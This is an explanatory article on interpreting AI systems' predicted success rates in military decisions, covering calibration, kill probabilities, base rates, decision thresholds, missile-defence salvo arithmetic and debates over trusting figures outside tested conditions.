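# How to interpret an AI system's predicted success rate in life-or-death military decisions

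## What a predicted success rate claims

A predicted success rate is a system's estimate, made before an action, of the probability that the action will achieve a stated result. Armed forces have used such figures for decades. Artillery and missile-defence planners calculate the chance that a shot will destroy its target, then use it to work out how many shots to fire. Newer decision software gives percentages for many more questions, such as whether an object in a drone image is a missile launcher, whether a group of people is hostile, or whether a proposed plan would work. The people who read these figures may have seconds to decide whether to use lethal force.

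*Military AI*, Oktenli's opinion article on who holds authority when machines advise, describes an operator whose system recommends an engagement with 87% confidence. That figure could be the share of objects with this label that are correctly labelled, of interceptors that hit in trials, of simulated battles that ended well, or of plans that a panel of officers approved. A language model could also have generated it without counting anything. In a vignette on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the officer in charge has a "confidence point nine four" and ninety seconds to authorise a strike, thirty of them for the legal adviser. Nobody can trace the origin of a number in that time, so somebody must do it beforehand.

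### Five kinds of number

A classifier is a model that assigns a label to an input, such as "truck" or "launcher" to a patch of a satellite image. It computes a raw score for every possible label, then usually rescales the scores so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The number attached to the model's output is called a confidence score, which Oktenli describes as a measure of how well the input matches patterns in the system's past data. It can be read as a probability only if it matches how often the label is correct over many cases. For example, about 87 in 100 of the objects that the model labels "launcher" at 0.87 must be launchers.

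War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* imagines a soldier whose pocket drone reports three men a kilometre away, with a 59% chance of being hostile. The article rightly treats this as a frequency, but it says the group "will be deemed hostile" in 59 cases out of 100. These three men either are hostile or are not, so the 59% should be the share of all groups with that score that are hostile, rather than the share deemed hostile. Someone has to check that share by means other than the software.

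Some scores are not even expressed as probabilities. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional case built from technology that the group says advanced militaries now use. In it, a system rates residents from 1 to 10 for their likelihood of belonging to the opposing army and treats everyone who scores seven or above as a member. A score of seven shows only where a person falls on that scale, not that they have a 70% chance of being a member. Finding that chance would require checking what share of the people who score seven belong to that army.

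A kill probability is the chance that one shot destroys its target under stated conditions. For missile defence, 38 North's *Layered Defenses and Interceptor Efficiency* puts it plainly as the probability that an individual interceptor will collide with and destroy a missile or warhead. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, gives the formal version. A damage function D(r) states how likely the weapon is to kill a target that it misses by a distance r, and the kill probability is the average of D(r) over all the misses that the weapon's errors produce. In the simplest case the weapon kills everything within a lethal radius R and nothing beyond it, and its errors scatter evenly around the target. Then

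kill probability = 1 − 0.5^(R²/CEP²)

where CEP, the circular error probable, is the radius of the circle that contains half the shots. If R is twice the CEP, the kill probability is 94%. If jamming doubles the error, the same weapon drops to 50%.

So a kill probability is correct if it matches the share of shots that kill, over many shots at that kind of target in those conditions. Washburn's formulas also assume that a shot either kills the target or leaves it untouched, an assumption he calls often unrealistic but says practically all analysis relies on. Combat records can replace trials. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* cites a report in The Guardian that software from Palantir, an American data company, recommends weapons based on stockpiles and "previous performance against similar targets". A success rate drawn from such records depends heavily on which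 past targets are counted as similar.

To estimate a success rate by simulation, analysts model the engagement, use random draws to decide each uncertain step, run the model thousands of times and count the runs in which the defence destroys the threat. A result of 87% means that the defence succeeded in 87% of the runs. The same rate applies to real engagements if the inputs are right and the modelled missiles behave like real ones, which analysts can learn only by comparing the model with real intercepts.

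Gronlund and Wright (2004), in *Missile Defense Agency Confusing Video Games with Reality*, a working paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticized a simulation that the US Missile Defense Agency had shown reporters, in which six interceptors destroyed all four warheads. The software assumed that each interceptor had a 91% kill probability. The two physicists objected that no flight test under remotely realistic conditions supported that value or any other. They calculated that with a kill probability of 10%, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is 99.9%. Even at 91%, the chance of stopping all four was about 81% if two interceptors targeted each of two warheads and one targeted each of the others.

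The agency's director had defended its models by showing that they reproduced an interceptor's speed during its boost phase. But the agency knew its own rocket engine and the Earth's gravity in advance, and did not know what an enemy's warhead would look like. Gronlund and Wright seem plainly right on this point. Their own preferred value, close to zero, was not based on intercept tests either, but on assessments of likely countermeasures. Two decades later, DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the fiscal 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, says that independent accreditation of the simulations has sped up, but still lists the lack of an accredited model for Patriot, the Army's main air-defence missile system, as a significant gap.

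An evaluator's rating gives the share of plans that passed the evaluator's judgement, but it is easy to mistake for a success rate. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports on DASH 3, a 2025 US Air Force experiment in which software and military staff drew up courses of action (proposed plans for carrying out a military task). Of the best tool's plans, 97% passed for "viability and tactical validity", against 48% of the plans that people wrote. The combat was simulated, so no plan was tested against a real enemy. The rating is accurate as a rating if other competent evaluators, using the same criteria, would pass the same plans. To be evidence about success, it would also need a record showing that plans that pass do better in the field than plans that fail.

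The evaluation behind the 97% did not test the weapons' kill probabilities, which "valid" plans took as inputs. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), people and software both received spreadsheets with unclassified approximations of the weapons' probabilities of defeating a given target. The rating also applies to only one version of the software. In the preceding experiment, DASH 2, AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, but not all of them would have worked, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

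Language models are the newest source of these percentages. When asked how likely a plan is to succeed, a language model can write "about 80%". It generates that answer from patterns in the text it learned from, and the figure need not be based on any count of past engagements. Like a human forecaster's figure, it would be correct if, once the outcomes of many such predictions were known, about 80% of the plans given an 80% chance had succeeded. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists estimating a course of action's odds of success among the uses that government and industry leaders have proposed for AI. It also cites research which found that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated.

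Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. A priority list ranks targets without giving their odds of success, though a reader could easily mistake a high rank for a high chance of success.

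### Success as a chain of conditions

Most of these numbers cover only one part of an engagement. To stop an incoming missile, a defender has to detect it, identify it as a threat, track it, hit it, and destroy it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time once the earlier steps have succeeded, all five succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For the operator's 87% to apply to the whole sequence, each step would have to succeed about 97% of the time. If the 87% covers only identification, the chance of destroying the missile is lower, and the screen does not show how much lower.

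Firing more shots repairs some links and leaves others as they were. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, separates the two:

chance of destroying a warhead = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

Here k is the kill probability of a single shot and n is the number of independent shots. P(track) combines everything that affects all the shots at once: whether the defence detects and tracks the warhead, classifies it correctly, and passes the data through its command system. If P(track) is 0.95 and k is 0.80, one shot has a 76% chance of destroying the warhead, and four shots have a combined chance of just under 95%. With forty shots the chance is still about 95%, because the defence doesn't fire at a warhead it has mistaken for a decoy. Washburn describes a similar effect with guns, where an error in the target's location makes all the rounds land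 close together in the wrong place.

The same defence can also have very different success rates, depending on what counts as success. Wilkening cites an American requirement for 95% confidence of destroying 95% of an attack. For an attack of twenty warheads, he reads this as a 0.95 probability that no more than one gets through, and he calculates that a defence that just meets this requirement has a 0.67 probability of stopping all twenty. If the warheads are nuclear, people in a targeted city would care about the second figure.

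The chain also shows where an opponent can interfere. A countermeasure is anything an opponent does to make a weapon, sensor or model fail, such as manoeuvring, jamming, or using decoys or camouflage. Wilkening sorts countermeasures to missile defence by which term of the model they lower. Stealth shaping and radar jamming reduce the chance of detection and tracking. Cooling a warhead so that an infrared seeker cannot lock on to it, or hiding it inside a large balloon, reduces the kill probability of an interceptor already in flight. Large numbers of decoys or small bomblets give the defence too much to shoot at. Weakening one step can greatly reduce the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If a decoy cuts correct identification from 95% to 50% and the other four steps stay at 95%, that chance falls from 77% to 41%.

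Even a figure for the complete chain covers only whether the target is destroyed, not whether it should have been attacked. The three men on the trail had a 59% chance of being hostile. If a strike has an 87% chance of killing them whoever they are, it has a 51% chance (0.87 × 0.59) of killing hostile fighters and a 36% chance (0.87 × 0.41) of killing people who are not hostile, and a weapon more likely to kill its target would raise both chances.

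Mint's *How AI is turbocharging the war in Iran* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a strike on an Iranian girls' primary school killed dozens of children on the opening day of the war. US military investigators think their own side probably carried it out. Whatever led to the strike, a kill probability could not have shown the danger to the children, because the calculation doesn't include who is in the building.

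Outcomes can also be a poor guide to whether a decision was sound. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff 2026), a US Army War College commentary, points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations. A commander who picks a plan with a 60% chance of success when every alternative has a 40% chance has chosen well, even though such choices will fail four times in ten.

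### Calibration and the Brier score

One engagement cannot show that a probability was wrong, unless the probability was 0 or 100%, so a fair test needs many forecasts. War on the Rocks cites the forecasts that gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 election. Many people took her defeat as proof that the models had failed, although an event with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

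A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the engagements it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to tell successes from failures in advance. A system that gives every engagement the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose among them. A system that gives 60% to every engagement that goes on to succeed and 55% to every one that fails is poorly calibrated, even though it separates the two groups perfectly.

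The Brier score measures both properties at once. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and square it. The average of these squares is the score, and lower is better. Suppose a system gives 90% to each of 100 engagements, and 70 succeed. Each success contributes (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and each failure contributes (0 − 0.9)², or 0.81. The average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Two other sets of forecasts for the same engagements would have scored better:

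| Forecasts for 100 engagements, of which 70 succeed | Calibrated | Separates good cases from bad | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% for all | No | No | 0.25 |
| 70% for all | Yes | No | 0.21 |
| 90% for fifty, of which 45 succeed; 50% for the other fifty, of which 25 succeed | Yes | Yes | 0.17 |

The top two rows differ by 0.04, which is the squared calibration error. The system predicted 90% when the actual rate was 70%, and 0.2² is 0.04. The further drop to 0.17 comes from discrimination. An operator with only enough interceptors for fifty engagements would gain nothing from the predictions in the middle row but a good deal from those in the bottom row. Developers can often correct poor calibration afterwards by adjusting a model's scores against known outcomes, but uniformly rescaling a constant 90% can't reveal which engagements were doubtful.

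Calibration is also a property of an average, so predictions can be well calibrated overall but unreliable for some types of cases. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) describes a talk to a US Army workshop by Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, on methods meant to include the right answer 95% of the time. Because that rate applies to all cases together, a method could meet it and still miss the right answer every time for a group that makes up less than 5% of cases. For example, a military system could meet its 95% rate over a year of engagements but fail in every one that involved a rare type of missile.

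Roth also cautioned that the promise holds only if new data come from the same distribution as the old. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was built and tested on and the cases it is now used on, and an adversary can cause it deliberately with countermeasures.

### Base rates, precision and plain chance

A detection is more likely to be correct when the thing sought is common. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are the thing sought, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly. Wilkening's model of warheads and decoys can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the defence recognises 95% of warheads and mistakes 10% of decoys for warheads. Against ten warheads and ten decoys, it flags an average of 9.5 warheads and one decoy, so its precision is 90%. If the opponent adds eighty more decoys, the same sensor flags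 an average of 9.5 warheads and nine decoys, and its precision falls to 51%.

A larger share of flags are wrong when the thing sought is rare. If a system with the same error rates screens 10,000 residents of a town, 100 of whom belong to an armed group, it flags 95 members and 990 others, so only about 9% of the people it flags are members. It would be accurate to say that the system recognises 95% of members, but an operator would be mistaken to read that figure as the chance that a flagged person is a member.

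More data removes only some of the uncertainty behind a percentage. Probasco and colleagues use the example of a coin. Enough tosses will make anyone nearly certain that it lands heads half the time, but they won't help predict the next toss. Similarly, a weapon that has hit eight times in ten test firings might have a true hit rate of 60% or 90%, a range statisticians express as a confidence interval. A thousand firings would narrow that range to within a few percentage points, but the next shot could still miss.

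Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an opponent's choice to guessing the next move in rock, paper, scissors. A 50% based on a thousand trials looks the same on a screen as a 50% that means nothing is known. More reconnaissance may improve the second figure, while the first requires a plan for what to do if the shot fails.

### Three views of how far to rely on it

People disagree about how much to rely on a predicted success rate, even when it is clear what the number measures. One view is that an operator should act on it wherever its record is better than unaided human judgement, and supporters can point to comparisons like the Air Force's 97% against 48%. Oktenli represents a second view, that a percentage means something only in the range of situations where someone has measured the system's performance, and that authority should pass back to people outside that range. Pfaff defends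 a third view, that people can in principle verify a classifier's output but not a plan's chance of success, and so should judge how well people and machines together adapt as events unfold. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether success rates from tests survive an enemy's countermeasures, whether anyone can establish afterwards what an attack did, whether the scores of learned models behave like probabilities, and whether people under pressure decide better or worse with a percentage in front of them. The third view also raises the question of whether, even in principle, a plan that commanders will carry out only once, against an enemy who reacts to it, has a success rate that anyone could check.

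## The case for acting on the number

People who favour acting on the number point out that an operator who ignores it still has to fire or hold fire, and either choice depends on some belief about how likely the shot is to work. Unless someone records that belief, nobody can compare it with the result or notice that an officer has been too hopeful for years. If the system predicts an 87% chance of success, its users can count how many such shots succeed and lower the figure if only 70% do.

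Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to military planning, have long made this case. Wilkening called the performance of future missile defences "highly conjectural" but built his model so that people could "concretely compare their differing expectations". Using such a model, two officials who disagree about whether a defence works may trace their disagreement to whether its radar will track 95% or 99% of warheads.

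Advocates of AI-assisted command add that the people it would assist also make mistakes. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the colonel who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, won over the leaders of Clarifai, one of its suppliers, by arguing that AI would help humans fight more precisely. Someone he introduced to Manson said that the US "regularly makes mistakes at war".

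The same programme quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that planning about a thousand targets for the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran campaign, he says, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. His figures describe output, and they would be the same even if many of the targets were wrong.

### Formulas against experts

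Most of the evidence that explicit calculation beats expert judgement comes from psychology. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

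A 1941 study compared how well psychiatric staff and a 30-item scale predicted the responses of 343 patients with schizophrenia to electroshock therapy. Overall, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%. Many of the scale's items were the kind of impressions psychiatrists form in their ordinary work. The scale combined these observations better than the staff did, but people still had to make them.

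The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty such comparisons in a 1954 book. Aegisdottir (2006) recounts that statistical methods were at least as accurate as experts in all but one, and Grove and Meehl say that the exception contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Their own survey covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was more accurate in 64, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. Results counted as roughly equal if the difference was smaller than about that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's data and more.

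*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10% in the full analysis. Kuncel and Ones (2013) found a larger advantage in hiring, where combining information by formula improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%, even compared with experts who knew the jobs well.

This is strong evidence against assuming that an experienced officer's intuition will outperform a formula, but weaker evidence for trusting any particular military system. People on parole don't study the formula to defeat it, and researchers could find out what happened to them. Grove and Meehl also counted only methods that always give the same prediction from the same data, which excludes a language model that gives 80% the first time and 65% the next.

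The survey also doesn't measure how well experts recognise when they should wait, which matters for weapons because an operator can often wait. Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which experts could reserve judgement but the formula had to predict every case. Those comparisons would have been unfair, because the experts could have skipped the hard cases.

### When to act

A probability can't settle a decision until someone weighs what is at stake. Let B be the gain if the action succeeds and C the harm if it fails, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability of success, the average value of acting is

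pB − (1 − p)C

Doing nothing has a value of zero by definition, so acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranged, that gives a threshold:

act if p > C/(B + C)

If the harm of failure equals the gain from success, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90%, so an operator should hold fire at 87% and shoot at 93%.

The rule can also show how a commander's decision weighs C against B. A commander who strikes at 59% is treating C as at most 0.59/0.41, or about 1.4, times B. For the three men on the trail, the harm of killing them if they are not hostile is being treated as at most 1.4 times the gain from killing them if they are. The commander may never have compared the two this way, and might decide differently after seeing the figure.

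*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies the same rule to computer security, where analysts decide which alerts to investigate. It assumes that missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a false alarm, which makes the threshold 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. An alert that is probably harmless can therefore still be worth investigating. In the paper's simulation, this threshold led to much lower losses than one of 70%. But the simulated analysts followed fixed rules, so the result doesn't show what real analysts would do.

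Chowdhury and Tanvir also point out that such thresholds are usually built into the model, where users can't see them. If targeting software marks an object in red above 90%, somebody has chosen a ratio of C to B, perhaps without realising it.

The rule's weakness is that it depends on p being right. Suppose C is nine times B, and the system says 90% when the true rate is 70%. The average value of acting is then

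0.7B − 0.3 × 9B = −2B

The operator follows the rule correctly, but each action loses on average twice what a success gains. Over a hundred actions, seventy successes gain 70B and thirty failures lose 270B. An underestimate does less harm in this case. If the true rate is 95% and the system predicts 85%, the operator holds fire and gives up an average gain of 0.5B per action.

Overconfidence does more harm as the stakes rise. When a system reports exactly the threshold value, the average loss from acting is the overstatement multiplied by B + C. If C is 99 times B, the threshold is 99%, and overstating the chance of success by ten percentage points loses 10B per action. The rule therefore needs the most accurate probabilities where mistakes are worst, and it can take hundreds of cases to distinguish a true success rate of 99% from one of 97%.

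Supporters can reply that an officer with the same false belief would lose as much, and that a stated number at least lets others find the error. This is a good reply as long as somebody learns how the decisions turned out.

### How four interceptors became 97%

Missile defenders often fire several interceptors at one target, so the success rate a decision-maker sees may be for all the shots combined. Wilkening's formula for the combined success rate of n independent shots is 1 − (1 − k)ⁿ, where k is the chance that a single shot succeeds. If two interceptors each have an 80% chance, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds.

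Planners can also use the formula to find how many shots they need. Curtis, in an opinion article for the defence site Warrior Maven, uses it to explain the practice of firing two or three interceptors at each ballistic missile. At 80% per shot, two are enough for a 95% chance of a kill and three for 99%. If the true figure were 25% per shot, a 99% chance would take about sixteen interceptors.

The 96% is correct only if the failure of one interceptor makes the failure of the other no more likely. Suppose that a shared fault, which Wilkening calls a common-mode failure, disables both interceptors 10% of the time, and that each interceptor still succeeds 80% of the time overall. When the fault is absent, each must then succeed 0.80/0.90, or 88.9%, of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds is

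0.90 × [1 − (1 − 0.889)²] = 0.889

With the shared fault, two interceptors stop the warhead 89% of the time, so it gets through 11% of the time instead of the 4% expected if their failures were independent. A third interceptor raises the success rate only to 89.9%, and adding more can't raise it above 90%. Single shots would succeed 80% of the time with or without the shared fault, so their success rate can't reveal it. Analysts have to find the fault directly or check whether interceptors fail together.

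*Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (Grego, 2014) describes two faults shared by multiple interceptors in the system that defends the United States against long-range missiles. In one design, vibration from the interceptor's own thrusters upset its guidance unit. A battery problem affected every version in service. The guidance fault would probably have appeared in an earlier test, but the interceptor in that test failed first because someone had left out a small piece of wire during manufacture.

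Extra interceptors can also interfere with each other. Wilkening notes that an interceptor's seeker may mistake an earlier interceptor for the target, and that the command system has to track every interceptor in flight. He treats four per target as a reasonable upper limit. A second layer of defence with its own sensors and interceptors can help more. Two layers that each stop 97% of warheads would together stop 99.9%, again assuming the layers have no fault in common. In his example of a two-layer defence facing 100 warheads, shared errors would have to stay below about 0.1%, and he concedes there are few ways to test this under realistic wartime conditions.

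In October 2017 President Trump misstated the best-known figure for a salvo (several interceptors fired at one target). He said that American missiles could "knock out a missile in the air 97 percent of the time", and that two would be sure to do it. According to the Washington Post fact-check reproduced in Independent Online News Reporter's *No, President Trump* (2017), the military had suggested 97% for four interceptors, not one.

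Panda and Narang (2017), in *Deadly Overconfidence*, reconstruct how the military might have reached the 97% figure. The interceptors had hit in 10 of 18 tests, or about 56%. If each shot has a 57% chance of a kill, four independent shots have a 97% chance of at least one (1 − 0.43⁴). Panda and Narang warn that a design flaw common to the interceptors would make the true figure lower.

Earlier official claims are consistent with the same kind of arithmetic. Mostly Missile Defense's *Updated List of Claims about GMD Effectiveness* (2017) includes a 2003 statement by Edward Aldridge, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, that effectiveness would be "in the 90 percent range". He explained that a defender could fire two interceptors at each target. For two interceptors to reach 90%, each would need a kill probability of about 68%.

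Patrick O'Reilly, the general in charge of the Missile Defense Agency, told senators in 2009 that his answer to the president would be "ninety percent plus". After he retired, he described a single interceptor's chance of a hit when the system was set up as "at least as good as a coin toss". The two statements are compatible if he had four interceptors in mind, because four independent shots at 50% each have a 94% chance of at least one hit.

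Other analysts assumed lower success rates per interceptor. Grego (2017), in *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*, used 40 to 50% and called even that generous because the tests took place under easy conditions. Carnegie Endowment (2017) used about 25%. The table shows the chance that at least one of four shots hits at each of these rates, first if the shots are independent and then if a shared fault disables all four 10% of the time, an assumption chosen for illustration.

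| Kill probability of one interceptor | Four independent shots | Four shots with a 10% shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57% (Panda and Narang) | 97% | 88% |
| 50% (Grego, upper value) | 94% | 86% |
| 40% (Grego, lower value) | 87% | 81% |
| 25% (Carnegie Endowment) | 68% | 66% |

If each of the four interceptors has a 57% chance of hitting, the shared fault raises the chance that a warhead gets through from 3% to 12%. If each has a 25% chance, the fault makes little difference, because all four often miss anyway. A high predicted success rate for a salvo therefore depends more on the assumption that interceptors fail independently than a low one does.

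The chance of stopping every missile falls further when an attack includes several. Panda and Narang calculate that it is 66% against eleven missiles, enough to use up all 44 interceptors then planned, even if each shot is independent and there are no decoys.

Trump's 97% figure could have affected a decision about war. Two interceptors that each succeed 97% of the time would stop a missile 99.9% of the time, while two that each succeed 57% of the time would stop it 82% of the time. Panda and Narang feared that a president who believed the higher figure might attack North Korea first and count on the interceptors to stop any missiles that survived. They argue that even a 3% chance of catastrophic damage to an American city should be unacceptable. Under the threshold rule, they think C is so large that 97% is below the threshold.

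The official figures have since gone up. In an October 2025 memo, the Missile Defense Agency claimed a "100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade", according to a Bloomberg report cited in a letter from Senator Markey's office. If 100% were the kill probability, a second interceptor would be pointless. The agency was disputing *A House of Dynamite*, a film in which missile defence fails. Grego (2025) sided with the film in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*.

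### Civilians, waiting and the law

Critics of the threshold rule object that a success rate leaves out the people nearby, the option of waiting and the commander's legal duties. Supporters can answer that these belong in B and C, and for civilian harm the answer works well up to a point. Suppose that a strike would do harm D to bystanders whether or not it killed its target. Subtracting D from both outcomes changes the rule to

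act if p > (C + D)/(B + C)

If B is 10, C is 30 and D is 0, the threshold is 75%. If D is 5, it rises to 87.5%. If D is greater than B, the threshold is above 100%, so no success rate can justify the strike. Such calculations can therefore rule out a strike, contrary to the common complaint that they always end in permission to fire.

The calculation can also include waiting as a third option with its own value. Suppose again that C is nine times B, and that another minute of observation would show for certain whether the strike would succeed. If the target has a 50% chance of still being there, waiting is worth 0.5pB, because the operator gains B only if the strike would succeed and the target has stayed. Acting now must therefore be worth more than 0.5pB, rather than more than zero, which raises the threshold from 90% to about 95%. Waiting is worth less when the target is about to move.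 Manson describes a case in which the US told Ukraine about a suspected Russian mobile missile launcher and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later.

Missile defenders can also wait, using a method Wilkening calls shoot-look-shoot. They fire one interceptor, check whether it hit, and fire a second only if the first missed. If each shot independently has an 80% chance of hitting, this gives the same 96% chance of destroying the target as firing both at once, but uses an average of 1.2 interceptors instead of 2. The defender needs enough time for a second shot and a reliable way to tell whether the first one hit. Wilkening concludes that the method probably isn't worth the cost for a small national defence, because it would need four to nine sites to cover the continental United States.

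The reply is less convincing when someone has to supply the values of B and C. The best argument for a stated probability was that people can score it against outcomes, but they can't use a record of engagements to check whether C should have been nine times B or ninety. An officer who wants to strike can also raise B until the threshold falls below the stated probability. Fixing the values beforehand would prevent that, but people would then be choosing them for a typical case, without knowing who would be in the building.

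Legal duties are even harder to express as a value of C. If C is large but finite for an unlawful attack, a big enough military gain will outweigh it, and the rule will recommend breaking the law. If C is infinite, the threshold is 100%, and the rule forbids every attack, since no identification is completely certain. Supporters can avoid both results by applying the rule only to options that are already lawful. But someone must then decide how certain an operator has to be that a person is a fighter before an attack is lawful, and that level of certainty can't be calculated from B and C.

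The reply fails completely when the probability is for the wrong event. Manson recounts that early in Maven, Microsoft found it too hard to make its algorithms recognise finer categories and settled for two, people and vehicles. The military wanted to tell men, women and children apart, as part of its legal duty to distinguish those it may attack from those it may not. The algorithms have since improved, but at that stage a 95% probability of "person" would have given an operator nothing to compare with a threshold for attacking a fighter, whatever the values of B and C.

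## The case for trusting the number only under tested conditions

The threshold rule is a bad guide when a system reports a 90% success rate and the true rate is 70%. Oktenli, an independent researcher who writes on command authority, thinks operators can't guard against that error because nothing on the screen shows whether the current case resembles those used to test the system.

Suppose developers test an air-defence system against one type of missile in clear weather and find that when it predicts an 87% chance of success, it succeeds 87% of the time. Those tests support trusting an 87% prediction against the same missile in similar weather. Against a new missile in heavy jamming, the system may still display 87%, because the model computes a score for any input it receives, but the true success rate could be 80% or 20%.

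Oktenli therefore wants every confidence score to come with the range of situations the system was validated in and a statement of whether the present case falls within it. If it doesn't, or if the calibrated confidence is too low for the stakes, the system's authority to act alone should shrink automatically and the decision should pass to a person. He prefers this rule to telling operators to trust machines appropriately, because a buyer can write it into a contract and an auditor can check it. He is also concerned about accountability, because an operator who approves a score they can't interpret leaves a record of human control even though the machine in effect decided.

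In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Oktenli describes how to enforce such limits. The check on authority sits outside the AI model, so an enemy who deceives the model can't also get it past the check. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits a fixed period for authorisation and aborts if none arrives. A drone might reposition itself freely, but would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

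Aborting by default suits a strike that can wait, but it suits missile defence much less well, because inaction lets the missile through. Passing the decision to a person also requires a working link to one. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to presume poor or no connectivity in most future operations. A drone out of radio contact cannot reach a person, so requiring it to hand over the decision amounts to requiring it to abort.

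### What counts as the same conditions

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives commanders a framework for judging whether a system suits a task. The framework covers the system's scope, its data, and how people and the system work together.

A system has a clear scope if its task is narrow, such as finding a sniper's blind spots in an image. But it can be used outside that scope even when no enemy interferes. A model that learned to identify flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The brief recommends extra scrutiny for predictions unless they rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data, as forecasts of where a ballistic missile will land do. Its greatest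 concern is chatbots that companies present as an all-purpose "battle buddy" for tasks from analysing intelligence to commanding drones. Because the range of uses for these products has not been defined, nobody can state their tested range.

The questions about data concern what the system has been able to learn. One sensor may flood it with reports from a single area, and some opponents hide or deceive better than others. Enemies also conceal their rare and valuable weapons, so the system has the fewest examples of the weapons that commanders most need it to recognise.

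The earlier paper by Probasco and colleagues suggests changing how the prediction is worded. Instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", a screen could state that unrest followed within a given number of weeks in 90% of the cases where three named indicators appeared. This is close to what Oktenli asks for, and it encourages the reader to consider whether this country is like the others. The screen should also give the number of cases, because a rate based on only ten is very uncertain.

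The US Navy already limits its Close-in Weapon System, a gun that defends ships at short range, in this way. The gun can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and a well-known protocol. Probasco and colleagues want similar rules for decision software, with commanders setting the time, place and context of its use and withdrawing it if conditions change. The gun is the easier case because it does one job, while planning software may face a different problem every day.

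### Recording conditions and spotting unfamiliar inputs

Testers have to record the tested range before anyone can tell whether a case falls inside it. For software that recognises vehicles, the record might cover the sensor, altitude, weather, terrain, season and type of camouflage, with the number of trials and the results for each combination. Six conditions with four settings each make 4,096 combinations (4⁶), and ten trials of each would take 40,960 trials, so testers will leave most combinations untested. A system may have a good record in snow and a good record at night, but none in snow at night. The U.S. Department of Defense's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

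A written record also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. To look for others, developers can add a detector of unfamiliar inputs. In one common design, they take images that come from the tested conditions but were held out of training, and measure how far each one is from the most similar training images. They compare features the model extracts, such as shapes and textures, rather than raw pixels. They set the warning threshold at the distance that only 5% of the held-out images exceed. The operator sees a warning when a new image is further away than that.

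By design, 5% of ordinary images also set off the alarm, so 2,000 ordinary images a day would produce 100 false alarms. In an article for The Cove, Oktenli argues that military systems should rank warnings by their consequence for the mission rather than by how anomalous the input is. That would at least help operators decide which of the 100 to examine.

Ranking can't help when the detector raises no alarm. The detector measures how closely an image resembles the training images, and decoys are built to resemble real targets. If an inflatable launcher matches a real one in every feature the model uses, it will receive a high score and set off no alarm. The same image can also come to mean something different. Suppose that militia fighters drove most of the pickup trucks on a road during testing, and that fleeing families now drive trucks that look the same.

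### Declining to answer

A system abstains when it withholds an answer because its confidence is below a threshold. The calibrated forecaster gave half of its 100 engagements a 90% chance of success and the other half a 50% chance. With a threshold of 80%, it answers only for the first half. The success rate among the engagements it recommends rises from 70% to 90%, although the model is no better.

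Now suppose that jamming leaves only ten clear cases in every hundred. The system recommends ten engagements, and nine succeed. Its success rate is still 90%, but it gives the operator no advice in the other ninety cases. Any report of the accuracy of a system that can abstain should include how often it answers.

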